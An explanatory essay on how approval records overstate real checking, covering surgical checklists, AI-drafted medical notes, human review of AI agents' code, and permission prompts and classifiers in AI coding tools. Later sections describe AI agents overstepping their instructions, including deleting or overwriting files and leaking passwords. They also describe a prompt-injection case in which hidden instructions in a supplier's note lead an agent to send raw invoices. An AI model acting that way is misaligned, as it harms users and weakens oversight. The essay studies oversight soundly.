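In operating theatres, a record can be compared more directly with the event it describes. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a checklist for surgical teams to go through aloud before the anaesthetic ("sign-in"), before the first cut ("time-out") and before the patient leaves the room ("sign-out"). Someone then records that the team has covered each item. This person attests to what the whole team did, so a false tick can hide the fact that several people did not speak.

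Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared electronic checklist records with video and audio recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen. A nurse filled in the 28-item checklist on a computer. Teams completed 89% of the items according to the electronic records, but 47% according to the recordings.

The gap between the record and the video is clearest in the sign-in. The record was nearly complete in 31 of the 45 operations, and 12 of the 15 sign-in items were ticked every time. But on video, no team covered more than 60% of the sign-in. Half of the teams finished the eight-item time-out in about 42 seconds or less. Teams skipped the sign-out entirely in nine operations, but the record showed it missing in only about three.

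The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. A nurse who silently read the patient's wristband got no credit, so some of the missing items were probably checks that nobody voiced. Those silent checks partly excuse the nurse, but they do less to justify the record, because the checklist is meant to let the whole team hear the answers. The filming probably didn't add to the omissions, since everyone in the room had agreed to it and people seldom become more careless when they know they are being filmed.

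Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, had found much the same at a children's hospital. According to Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, staff there documented the checks before the first cut as complete in 100% of cases, but most of the individual items were not done as designed, or not done at all. Levy and colleagues blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist.

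In *Objective Assessment of Checklist Fidelity Using Digital Audio Recording*, Salgado, Barber and Danic (2019) used sound recordings and a scoring system to find that teams precisely executed the checklist 73.6% of the time. The hospital had previously reported 97.6% compliance. This is the smallest gap of the group, and the earlier figure may have used a looser definition of compliance. Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021) found the largest gap in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* They watched teams at a hospital whose patient notes showed 100% compliance, and put the real figure at 3.5%.

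*Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (Pickering et al., 2013) reports on 294 operations observed at five British hospitals. Teams attempted the time-out in 87% of them but communicated all the information in only 141 (48%). Administrative audits had indicated that teams used the checklist in 95% of cases.

*Barriers to staff adoption of a surgical safety checklist* (Fourcade, Blache and colleagues, 2012) examined the records of 1,440 operations at 18 cancer centres in France in January 2010, the month the country introduced its mandatory version of the checklist, and collected 1,299 checklists. On average, 90% of a centre's records contained a checklist and 61% contained one with every item ticked. Both figures come from paper records, which don't show whether staff did the checks. Interviewees at five centres said that staff might tick items they had not checked,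 for instance at the end of the day to satisfy an audit. But during 20 hours of observation at two centres, the researchers saw many items left unchecked and no false ticks.

| Study | What the records indicated | What observers or recordings found |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | Checks before the first cut complete in 100% of cases | Most items not done as designed, or not done |
| Pickering and colleagues | Checklist used in 95% of cases | All time-out information communicated in 48% |
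| Salgado and colleagues | 97.6% compliance | Precisely executed 73.6% of the time |
| Brown and colleagues | 100% compliance | 3.5% compliance |
| Møller and colleagues | 89% of items completed | 47% of items completed |
| Fourcade and colleagues | 61% of records held a fully ticked checklist | No rate measured; no false ticks in 20 hours |

The rows use different definitions of a completed checklist, so ranking the hospitals by them would be a mistake. Some of the documented figures also cover different operations from the observed ones. Only the Copenhagen study compared the record of each operation with its recording, so its gap between documented and observed completion is the most trustworthy.

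About three in ten of the French records had a checklist with at least one item left unticked. That may be to the teams' credit, since a blank at least shows that a check may be missing. But staff at eight centres found the yes-or-no answers ambiguous, because a "yes" beside "allergies" could mean that the patient had an allergy or that somebody had asked. Nurses also worried about signing for surgeons and anaesthetists who did not always listen when the items were read out.

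False ticks mislead researchers as well as hospital managers. Nearly all large community hospitals in Ontario reported 99% to 100% compliance with surgical checklists, but deaths and complications did not fall. Biffl and colleagues considered two explanations plausible, that checklists do less good than the early studies suggested and that the Ontario teams were not really doing them. Reported compliance can't distinguish between these explanations, so a hospital with similar results can't tell whether to drop its checklist or make sure staff carry it out.

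Teams can close much of the gap. At Brown and colleagues' hospital, observed compliance rose from 3.5% to 63% after staff replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, coached the teams and adjusted the process in response to complaints. ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organisation, described a children's hospital that raised compliance from 30% to 96% over two years, partly by clarifying the checklist's terms and standardising how teams carried it out.

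### When software writes the first answer

Doctors increasingly start from text they did not write. Software drafts replies to patients' messages, and "AI scribes" listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. The doctor reads the draft, changes it if necessary and signs. There is only one signature, but the doctor, like the second nurse, sees a proposed answer before deciding on one.

Say a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The draft says yes, with food, for a few days, and to get in touch if the pain persists. That is sensible advice for most people, but her chart shows that she takes a blood thinner, which makes ibuprofen risky. A doctor answering the question from scratch would probably look at her medicines first. A doctor who starts from the draft checks it for errors instead, and every sentence looks fine because the error is a missing warning, which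 nothing on the screen flags.

A doctor reviewing a scribe's note was in the room with the patient, so the doctor's memory is an independent source to check the draft against. If the draft records "no chest pain" but the patient mentioned tightness on the stairs, the doctor can catch the error. But a doctor who signs twenty notes at the end of the day may remember little about the ninth patient beyond what is in the draft, and then memory no longer provides an independent check.

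How much this matters depends on what share of the drafts' errors the doctor catches. Suppose that 5 in 100 drafts contain a serious error, as do 2 in 100 replies that a doctor writes without help. If the doctor catches 80% of the errors, 1 bad reply in 100 goes out, and the software has halved the harm. If seeing the draft first lowers that share to 40%, 3 in 100 go out, and patients are worse off than without the software. In both cases the software is equally accurate, and the doctor's signature is equally good evidence of who sent the reply.

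Westbrook's results for nurses are a reason to worry about the second case, but the comparison has limits. A dose has one right answer, while a reply to a patient has many acceptable ones, and a draft can help by including a point that a tired doctor would have forgotten. The results therefore suggest where to look for problems in AI drafting, but not how large those problems are.

How much a doctor edits drafts before sending them indicates how carefully the doctor reviewed them only if we also know which drafts were wrong and whether the edits corrected them. If 95 of 100 drafts are correct, a careful doctor may well send those 95 unchanged. Another doctor may edit half of the drafts, adding a greeting or cutting a sentence, without ever opening the chart.

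The order of work also matters. A doctor who reads the chart, decides "no ibuprofen, try paracetamol" and then has the software turn that into a courteous reply still saves the typing. The draft cannot influence the medical decision, because the doctor has already made it, and the doctor only has to check that the reply matches it. A doctor who waits for the draft before deciding saves more time, but partly by spending less time on the review.

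## Code review approvals and what they record

Programmers increasingly approve code written by AI, much as doctors approve AI-drafted notes. Their approvals are unusually easy to study because many software projects are public, and GitHub, the website that hosts most of them, records who approved what and when. Researchers have used these records to measure how people review code written by AI agents.

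### From a proposed change to an approval

Suppose an online shop charges £4 for delivery, and Tom wants to make delivery free on orders over £50. He edits a copy of the shop's code and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add his edits to the main code. GitHub shows the lines he added and removed (the diff), and automated tests run on the new version.

His colleague Mei reads the diff. She can comment on a particular line, perhaps to ask whether the £50 includes tax. She then submits her review as an approval, a request for changes or a comment with no verdict. Many projects require an approval from someone other than the author. Somebody then merges the pull request, which makes Tom's edits part of the main code.

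*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), a study of twelve weeks of programming at Manji's own London startup, lists the contents of a stored approval: an account, a revision (one exact version of the code), a state ("approved") and a time. Mei's approval therefore establishes that someone using her account approved this version at, say, 14:32. It does not record how much of the diff she read, whether she ran the code or what she thought she was vouching for.

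Approvals can also lose their conditions. An engineer at Manji's company approved two pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that could otherwise be mistaken for a valid one. GitHub stored both as ordinary approvals, and the technical lead's account merged both without the fix.

The account name on an approval can also mislead. Manji was that technical lead and ran many AI coding sessions through a personal GitHub account. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, excluding routine bot updates, the company merged 263 pull requests into its main code. Every one had an approval from an account other than the author's, but for 71 of them (27%), the only such approval came from an AI session using Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions personally and left others to the AI without noting which, so nobody can now work out how many of the 71 lacked a human decision.

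An approval no longer has to come from a person's account. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option, off by default, that lets its AI reviewer give approvals that count towards the number a project requires. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended the same reviewer to pull requests opened by bots, including its own coding agent. A project could therefore have one AI write a change and another approve it, though the approval would at least carry Copilot's name. Older records are easier to interpret. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that those reviewed only by AI had comments but no approvals.

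### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, asked whether people become less careful with AI agents' code as they get used to reviewing it. They used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that AI agents submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects, and selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. These people submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. Yu and colleagues compared each person's earliest reviews with their latest.

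| Measure | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and inline comments fell by 22%. The rise in approval is smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%, when each person's reviews are split into an earlier and a later half. That is the safer figure because giving every reviewer equal weight produces almost the same result, so a few very busy people can't be responsible for it. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for the rest. Even in the latest tenth of reviews, reviewers withheld approval more than half the time, so this is a less extreme case than the 50 denials in ten seconds that a former Cigna doctor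 described.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had longer queues and spent less time actively reading, but they did not measure reading time. A pull request approved the next morning has the same delay whether the reviewer read it for five seconds or an hour.

To test whether these reviewers were becoming more lenient about everything, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved human-written code 37.8% of the time and agents' code 30.7% of the time. By June, the human figure had fallen to 29.1%, and the agents' figure was about 10 points higher. General leniency would have raised both figures.

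This comparison is by month, though, and does not follow individual reviewers, because too few of them had enough reviews in both periods. The work may also have changed. If teams began giving agents the easy jobs, people would have been left with the hard ones, and approval rates would have moved apart even if reviewers were as careful as before.

### Habituation or justified trust

Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, in which reviewers saw one harmless pull request after another and gradually stopped looking closely, as Dana did with her payslips. Alternatively, the agents' code may have improved, or reviewers may have learned from experience how good it already was, and they were right to approve more of it. The study's four main agents all received updates during 2025.

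The main argument for habituation is that the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). Yu and colleagues reason that a reviewer with justified trust would approve more often but inspect the code just as thoroughly.

Inspection and commenting are different things, however. A reviewer who reads every line of a flawless change has nothing to write. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pull requests contain a defect and that reviewers catch 60% of them, leaving one comment for each. Comments can then fall by 22% in two ways:

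| Situation | Defective | Caught, with a comment | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Agents improve, reviewers stay as careful | 78 | 47 | 31 |
| Agents stay the same, reviewers become less careful | 100 | 47 | 53 |

GitHub's records would look the same in the last two rows, with 47 comments and more approvals than before, but users would encounter 31 defects in one case and 53 in the other.

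Yu and colleagues make a better argument from timing. Approval should depend on the date if the agents were simply improving, and on how many reviews each person had already done if reviewers were getting used to the agents. They fitted a model with both factors for each of 343 reviewers and found that experience mattered, while the date made little difference. But the two factors are hard to separate, because each person's experience increases over time and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews.

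Experience can also improve the code that a reviewer receives. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined by no one except the developer who had set the agent to work. Over several months, that developer presumably learns which jobs the agent does well and how to describe them. Approvals would then rise with experience because the code was better, even if the agent never changed.

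The remaining checks are weaker. People who reviewed code from several agents became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts. This might reflect the reviewers' habits, but it might equally mean that all three agents had improved. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so a drop in size does not explain the rise in approval, but a ten-line change can be much harder to get right than a hundred-line one.

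Agarwal and colleagues also found a trend that they regard as the opposite of habituation. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had dropped to about 14%, close to the rate for human-written code. The two findings may be compatible, because Agarwal and colleagues checked whether reviews took place, while Yu and colleagues looked at what they contained. Similarly, the nurses in Westbrook's study made nearly all of the required double-checks, but hardly any of them independently.

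Agarwal and colleagues caution that their results depend on how the developer who invoked the agent is classified. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

To tell habituation from justified trust, researchers would need to know how good the code was. They could link each approval to the bugs, security fixes and reversals that followed, and see whether defects per merged pull request rose or fell as reviewers gained experience. A level rate would be inconclusive, because better agents could offset less careful reviewers. More directly, experienced programmers could re-examine a random sample of early and late pull requests without knowing the dates or the original verdicts. Their findings would give an estimate of the defect rate at each stage, and comparing them with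 the original reviews would show how many of those defects the reviewers had caught. Yu and colleagues had no such data and acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

If the data suggested that the trust was justified, merging the code with less checking might be sensible, but approvals given without examining it would still be false, as Dana's approvals of correct letters were.

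### Who reviews the code that agents write

All of the people Yu and colleagues studied did at least submit reviews. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used the same public collection to find out how many agent-written pull requests get a review, and from whom. Of 33,596 pull requests:

- 61.4% had no recorded review.
- 22.7% had reviews only from AI.
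- 15.9% had some human participation, usually alongside AI.

Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, so the first figure would include any pull request that someone read in full and approved without commenting.

It also depends heavily on one company's tool. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) reconstructed 29,585 pull request histories from the collection, about 70% of which involved OpenAI's coding tools. Of the OpenAI pull requests, 76.5% went straight from the initial work to a merge or closure without a recorded review phase, compared with 34.6% for a rival tool, Cursor. Some developers may have read the code before opening the pull request, which GitHub would not record.

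People seem to review agents' code about as often as human-written code. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, humans took part in reviewing 30.1% of those written by agents and 30.8% of those written by people. But their comments on agents' code were more often instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failing test. In these projects, such instructions made up 25.9% of human comments on agents' code and 1.6% on human-written code. Across the full sample, they made up 28.4% of human comments on agents' pull requests.

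Duma and colleagues identified instructions to agents by looking for an agent's name near a verb such as "fix" or "run". This method can't distinguish a reviewer who read the code closely and found a problem from one who saw a red mark beside the tests and passed the job back without opening the code. Their category of ordinary human review is just as mixed, because it includes "thanks" and "LGTM", short for "looks good to me".

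Counts of reviews or comments can greatly overstate human oversight. In this sample, 12,975 pull requests had at least one review, but in 7,625 of them the only reviewer was an AI. The sample also had 39,122 comments, of which people wrote 11,118. Removing instructions to AI and messages to other automated tools leaves 7,175 comments, or 18% of the total, and these still include comments such as "thanks".

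Some rules for counting reviewed changes date from a time when the author was usually a person. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) treated a change as reviewed if one account opened the pull request and a different one merged it, even if the first belonged to a bot. Chung and Hassan found that with three of the five tools, agents started at least 96% of pull requests but made fewer than 0.1% of the merges. The 2022 rule would count most of those pull requests that were merged as reviewed, even if the person merging only pressed "merge". That might not even have been a person, because Chung and Hassan classified accounts mainly by type and name and would have counted an AI session using an account like Manji's as human.

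Longer discussions are ambiguous evidence of scrutiny for similar reasons. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds over AI-written code than over human-written code. This is evidence that scrutiny has not simply collapsed, but an extra round may just be a reviewer asking an agent to try again.

Reviews under a person's name can also rest on an AI's reading. One of the two engineers Manji surveyed had AI agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings before posting it. "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line," the engineer wrote. As with the primed check in hospitals, the engineer is well placed to reject a false alarm from the agents but less likely to notice a problem they missed. One of the engineer's most useful catches came from separately running a test that had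 passed in the automated check. It failed in three of five runs.

### When the code changes after approval

Suppose Mei reads all of Tom's delivery change on Monday and approves it. On Tuesday Tom notices that the code ignores discount vouchers, adds six lines to handle them and merges the result. Mei's approval was accurate for the version she read, but the shop is now running six lines that only Tom has read. The pull request still shows her approval, so anyone who checks only for an approval will miss the problem.

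Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024), in *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, studied superficial reviews and changes made after approval in five large software projects. In 64.7% of the pull requests, the review contained no comments. The researchers examined reviews by hand and found superficial ones 3.5 times as often among those without comments as among those with them. Pull requests with comment-free reviews also tended to have more changes after approval, so their approvals were more likely to be attached to a different version from the one reviewed.

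Gön and colleagues found that developers were no more likely to reopen the related issues, the bug reports or requests that a pull request was meant to resolve, when the review had no comments. This is only modest reassurance, since a bug introduced by the pull request would probably be reported as a new issue. Comment-free reviews may also be more common for simple changes, which would have fewer bugs anyway.

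Manji's records show that approvals can often fall out of date when AI agents do much of the work. In less than three weeks, later changes made 106 approvals out of date, on 84 of 332 pull requests. In 29 cases the only changes were updates merged from the main branch, and in 26 someone had added new work to the approved version. In the other 51, a developer or an agent had rewritten the pull request's history, which no longer included the approved version.

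The company's settings cancelled these approvals automatically, and 83 of the 84 pull requests received a new one before merging. A new approval doesn't necessarily mean that someone reviewed the change again. The engineer who relied on AI agents said that re-approving a change took "close to zero effort" when the diff had stayed the same. Spending so little effort is reasonable if the diff is unchanged, but the stored approval looks the same whether the engineer confirmed this or assumed it.

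Approvals of separate parts can create a similar problem. On 14 October an AI agent was combining a chain of eight pull requests that an engineer had approved, and it merged seven of them in 58 seconds. Each merge altered the next pull request in the chain, so six were merged with approvals that named an earlier version. These merges affected only working copies, and the engineer approved the combined change, which was 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, before it reached the main code. That approval would be the same whether the engineer had studied how the parts worked together or relied on having seen each of them before.

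### What reviewers say they need

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about code written by people and code written mainly by AI, and 61.1% said they required stronger evidence before approving the AI's code.

| Answer | Human-written code | AI-written code |
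|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks approval while part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves and notes the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Stops reviewing if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests for AI-written code than for human-written code, but less willing to treat a pass as sufficient. An AI that gets the £50 threshold wrong can write both the wrong calculation and a test that expects the wrong answer, and the test will pass. Reviewers of human-written code could also ask the author what they had intended, but the person who submitted AI-written code may not know what was intended.

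These requirements sound stricter than the behaviour in GitHub's records, but the survey answers were self-reported, and respondents may have described their best reviews. One question also asked what makes AI-written code harder to approve, which presumes that it is harder. The survey took place later than most of the reviews that Yu and Duma analysed and involved different people. Respondents who had reviewed more AI-written code had a slightly smaller gap between their trust in AI-written and human-written code. This could reflect either habituation or justified trust, but the association was too weak to support a firm conclusion.

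An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, came closer to observing actual decisions. In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The code's complexity varied, as did whether it was labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This matters for AI-written code because about a quarter of the survey respondents who found it harder to approve complained of its volume and scope, and a similar share complained of needless complexity or duplication.

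## Human approvals in the logs of AI agents

People can review code after it is written, but an AI agent also needs approvals while it works, because a command can delete files or send data before anyone sees the result. A person can give one of these approvals with a single key press, and software can give them too.

### From a request to an action

Suppose Priya works at a small museum and asks a coding agent to free some space on the office computer. The language model inside the agent can only write text, so it writes a command to delete a folder called "archive". A surrounding program, the harness, decides what happens to the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares six major harnesses and describes the usual sequence. The harness checks the command against its rules, then runs it at once, refuses it, or shows it to Priya and waits for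 her answer. If she allows it, the harness runs it and passes the output back to the model, which writes the next command. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in a session.

A second AI model may answer in Priya's place. Anthropic, an AI company, describes such a system for its coding agent, Claude Code, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In this mode, the agent can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without asking. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that compares each action with the user's request and allows or blocks it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

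### Five events behind one entry

Suppose the "archive" folder is gone, and the log entry contains the command, the time, Priya's account and the word "approved". At least five different events could have produced that entry.

| What happened | What let the command run | Did a person examine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Priya read the command and pressed "yes" | Her decision | Yes |
| Priya pressed "yes" without reading | Her key press | No |
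| She had earlier told the harness not to ask about such commands | A standing approval | No, though she may have thought about the rule |
| She had switched the permission checks off | Nothing stopped it | No |
| A classifier judged the command acceptable | An AI model | No |

The harness can distinguish an approval given by key press from one given by a rule or a classifier, and a log could record which it was. But the harness receives the same key press whether or not Priya read the command.

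The usual meaning of a log entry can also change without the user doing anything. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August new sessions on several plans would use the classifier unless the user had chosen otherwise. If Priya never changed her settings, an approval from July may record her click, while one from September may record the classifier's decision.

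When an agent delegates part of its job to a second agent, the second agent receives the instruction where a user's message would normally appear. The work then seems fully authorised to anyone who sees only the second agent's session, even if the user never asked for it. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the task at the handover, while it is still possible to tell that the first agent came up with it.

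### Standing approvals

A standing approval is a rule that approves a class of future actions. When Priya tells the harness not to ask again, nobody knows yet which commands the rule will let through. This goes further than batch signing, because the 50 letters on Dana's list already existed when she ticked "select all".

Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that offers such a rule. The user had asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex offered to run a short script and gave the option "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". Because `sed -i` edits files in place, a user who wanted one word changed could end up approving later edits to quite different files.

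Rules that allow a programming language are broader still. A user who is tired of approving small Python scripts may allow every command that begins with "python". A Python program can delete a folder as easily as a delete command can, so this rule covers nearly anything the agent might do.

Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for languages such as Python that were "essentially equivalent in practice". It is unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule, so the share of active users who had in effect waived the prompts could be 48% or about 24%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

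A narrow standing approval can be sensible. If Priya lets the agent run a program that only reformats code, she has made one decision about a harmless class of actions. As with Dana's list, the record is misleading if it shows that decision as 200 separate approvals.

Users without a software background may be less willing to commit themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action, while another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things.

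The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then stopped about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that had no rules, after adjustment. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in the rule-setting group, a person had individually approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

It is unclear why setting rules made people more permissive. They may have felt that the rules already protected them. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rule-setting group, so the groups may have differed slightly from the start.

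### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, having earlier reported 93%. The company interprets the high rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. It may be right, but careful users would also approve nearly all prompts, because most commands are routine.

Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Before a larger job, Claude can describe its plan and ask the user to approve it as a whole. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they clearly don't approve everything they are shown. But a plan is easier to understand than a command, and users may reject one because they want a different design rather than because it is dangerous, so the rates for plans and commands can't be treated as measures of the same kind of care.

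Developers' own descriptions are mixed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skimmed them.
- 20.6% said they approved by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

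"There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one interviewee said. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of a faster tool. People probably understate their own carelessness in a survey, so the share who approve by default may be higher than reported.

About three-quarters of them also said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This makes sense if the prompt shows which requests those are, but a command to run a Python script looks the same whether the script counts files or deletes them.

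### One dangerous command in each session

To find out whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

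Of the 1,053 commands, the testers refused 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The 13.6% catch rate is the product rd, where r is the share of prompts that testers read and d is the share of dangerous prompts they recognised among those they read. Testers could have read about 15% of the prompts and caught nine in ten of the dangerous ones they read, or they could have read every prompt and recognised few of the dangerous ones. In the first case they would need a reason to read the prompts, and in the second they would need a better explanation of the command.

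Judging by the table, adding human review after the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. As with nurses and confusing drug names, the cases that were hard for one checker seem to have been hard for the other, although six cases are too few for a precise estimate.

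Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% of those that appeared early but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like the habituation that Yu and colleagues suspected in code reviewers, and here the commands were known to be dangerous. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Someone who clicks quickly will reach the fiftieth prompt sooner and might have missed a dangerous command at the start as well. Anthropic did not report whether it chose the command's position at random, which would help to settle this.

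The experiment does not establish how people behave on their own projects. A developer with a week of unsaved work might read more carefully than the testers, who had little reason to worry about deleting files in an environment that existed only for the study. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. It is unclear which effect was larger.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, to see whether its classifier could replace the prompts, and agents that run for hours without interruption are more useful to its customers. An 89% catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%. An earlier version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real commands from employees, so the classifier didn't get its score by blocking everything. But that version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which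 an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged the user's consent. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Automated approval can therefore fail much as a careless reading of a standing rule does, by stretching what the user said to cover an action they never considered.

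Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those using the classifier. This supports the experiment's result, but users choose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

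### What the prompt leaves out

Many approval prompts contain little that even a careful reader could judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed the prompts in commercial products and found that most show a raw command on a single line. Under the definition of review used for Dana, looking at that line counts as a review only for defects that someone could notice from it.

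Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, covering February 2024 to March 2026. The reports included wiped drives, overwritten source code and leaked passwords, as well as weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without approving them individually, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. In one case the agent asked to run `python3 setup.py`, an ordinary way of installing software. Approving this authorised whatever code the file contained, which the prompt did not show.

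People chose to publish these reports of agents damaging files, so the reports can't show how often such damage happens or how often approval prompts are the cause. Many users who approved a harmless command without understanding it would have had nothing to report. The reports do show that a person can read a prompt, approve the command in good faith and still have no idea what it will do.

A request for approval may not reveal a problem created in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal,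 so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoices.

The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. They divided the volunteers among four kinds of prompt:

- With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests.
- With the exact details of the action added, they approved 43.3%.
- With the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps as well, they approved 32.5%.
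- With the same facts arranged to show how the earlier steps led to the consequence, they approved 24.2%.

People with better information clearly made fewer mistakes, but they took about twice as long to decide. The benefit of arranging the facts is less certain, because the margin of uncertainty for the last step included no improvement. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests when they had more information.

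Even with the worst prompt, these volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants did even better when they decided on each action.

| Study | People deciding | Harmful or unrequested actions | Share they stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 professional testers | 1 in each session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
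| Hossain and colleagues, arranged facts | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

How closely people check requests probably depends heavily on how often they find a bad one. In the smaller studies, judging requests was the whole task, and at least a third of the requests were bad. Anthropic's testers were coding and saw one bad request among what may have been dozens of harmless ones, which is closer to Priya's situation. The kinds of harm also differed. Some of the unrequested actions in Yan's study were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants allowed. So neither the 13.6% figure nor the higher figures from short sessions full of suspicious requests should serve as a general measure of human oversight.

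### Why asking about everything can be less safe

An obvious response to a dangerous command that slipped through is to make the agent ask more often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens if each extra question tires the person who answers. In the model, a guard gives every action a risk score. It lets low-scoring actions run and passes the rest to a reviewer, who can handle a certain number before becoming less reliable:

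R(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

R(n) is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action when it is the nth request they review, and C is their capacity. When C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. R(n) then falls by two percentage points per request, to 60% at the 45th, and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

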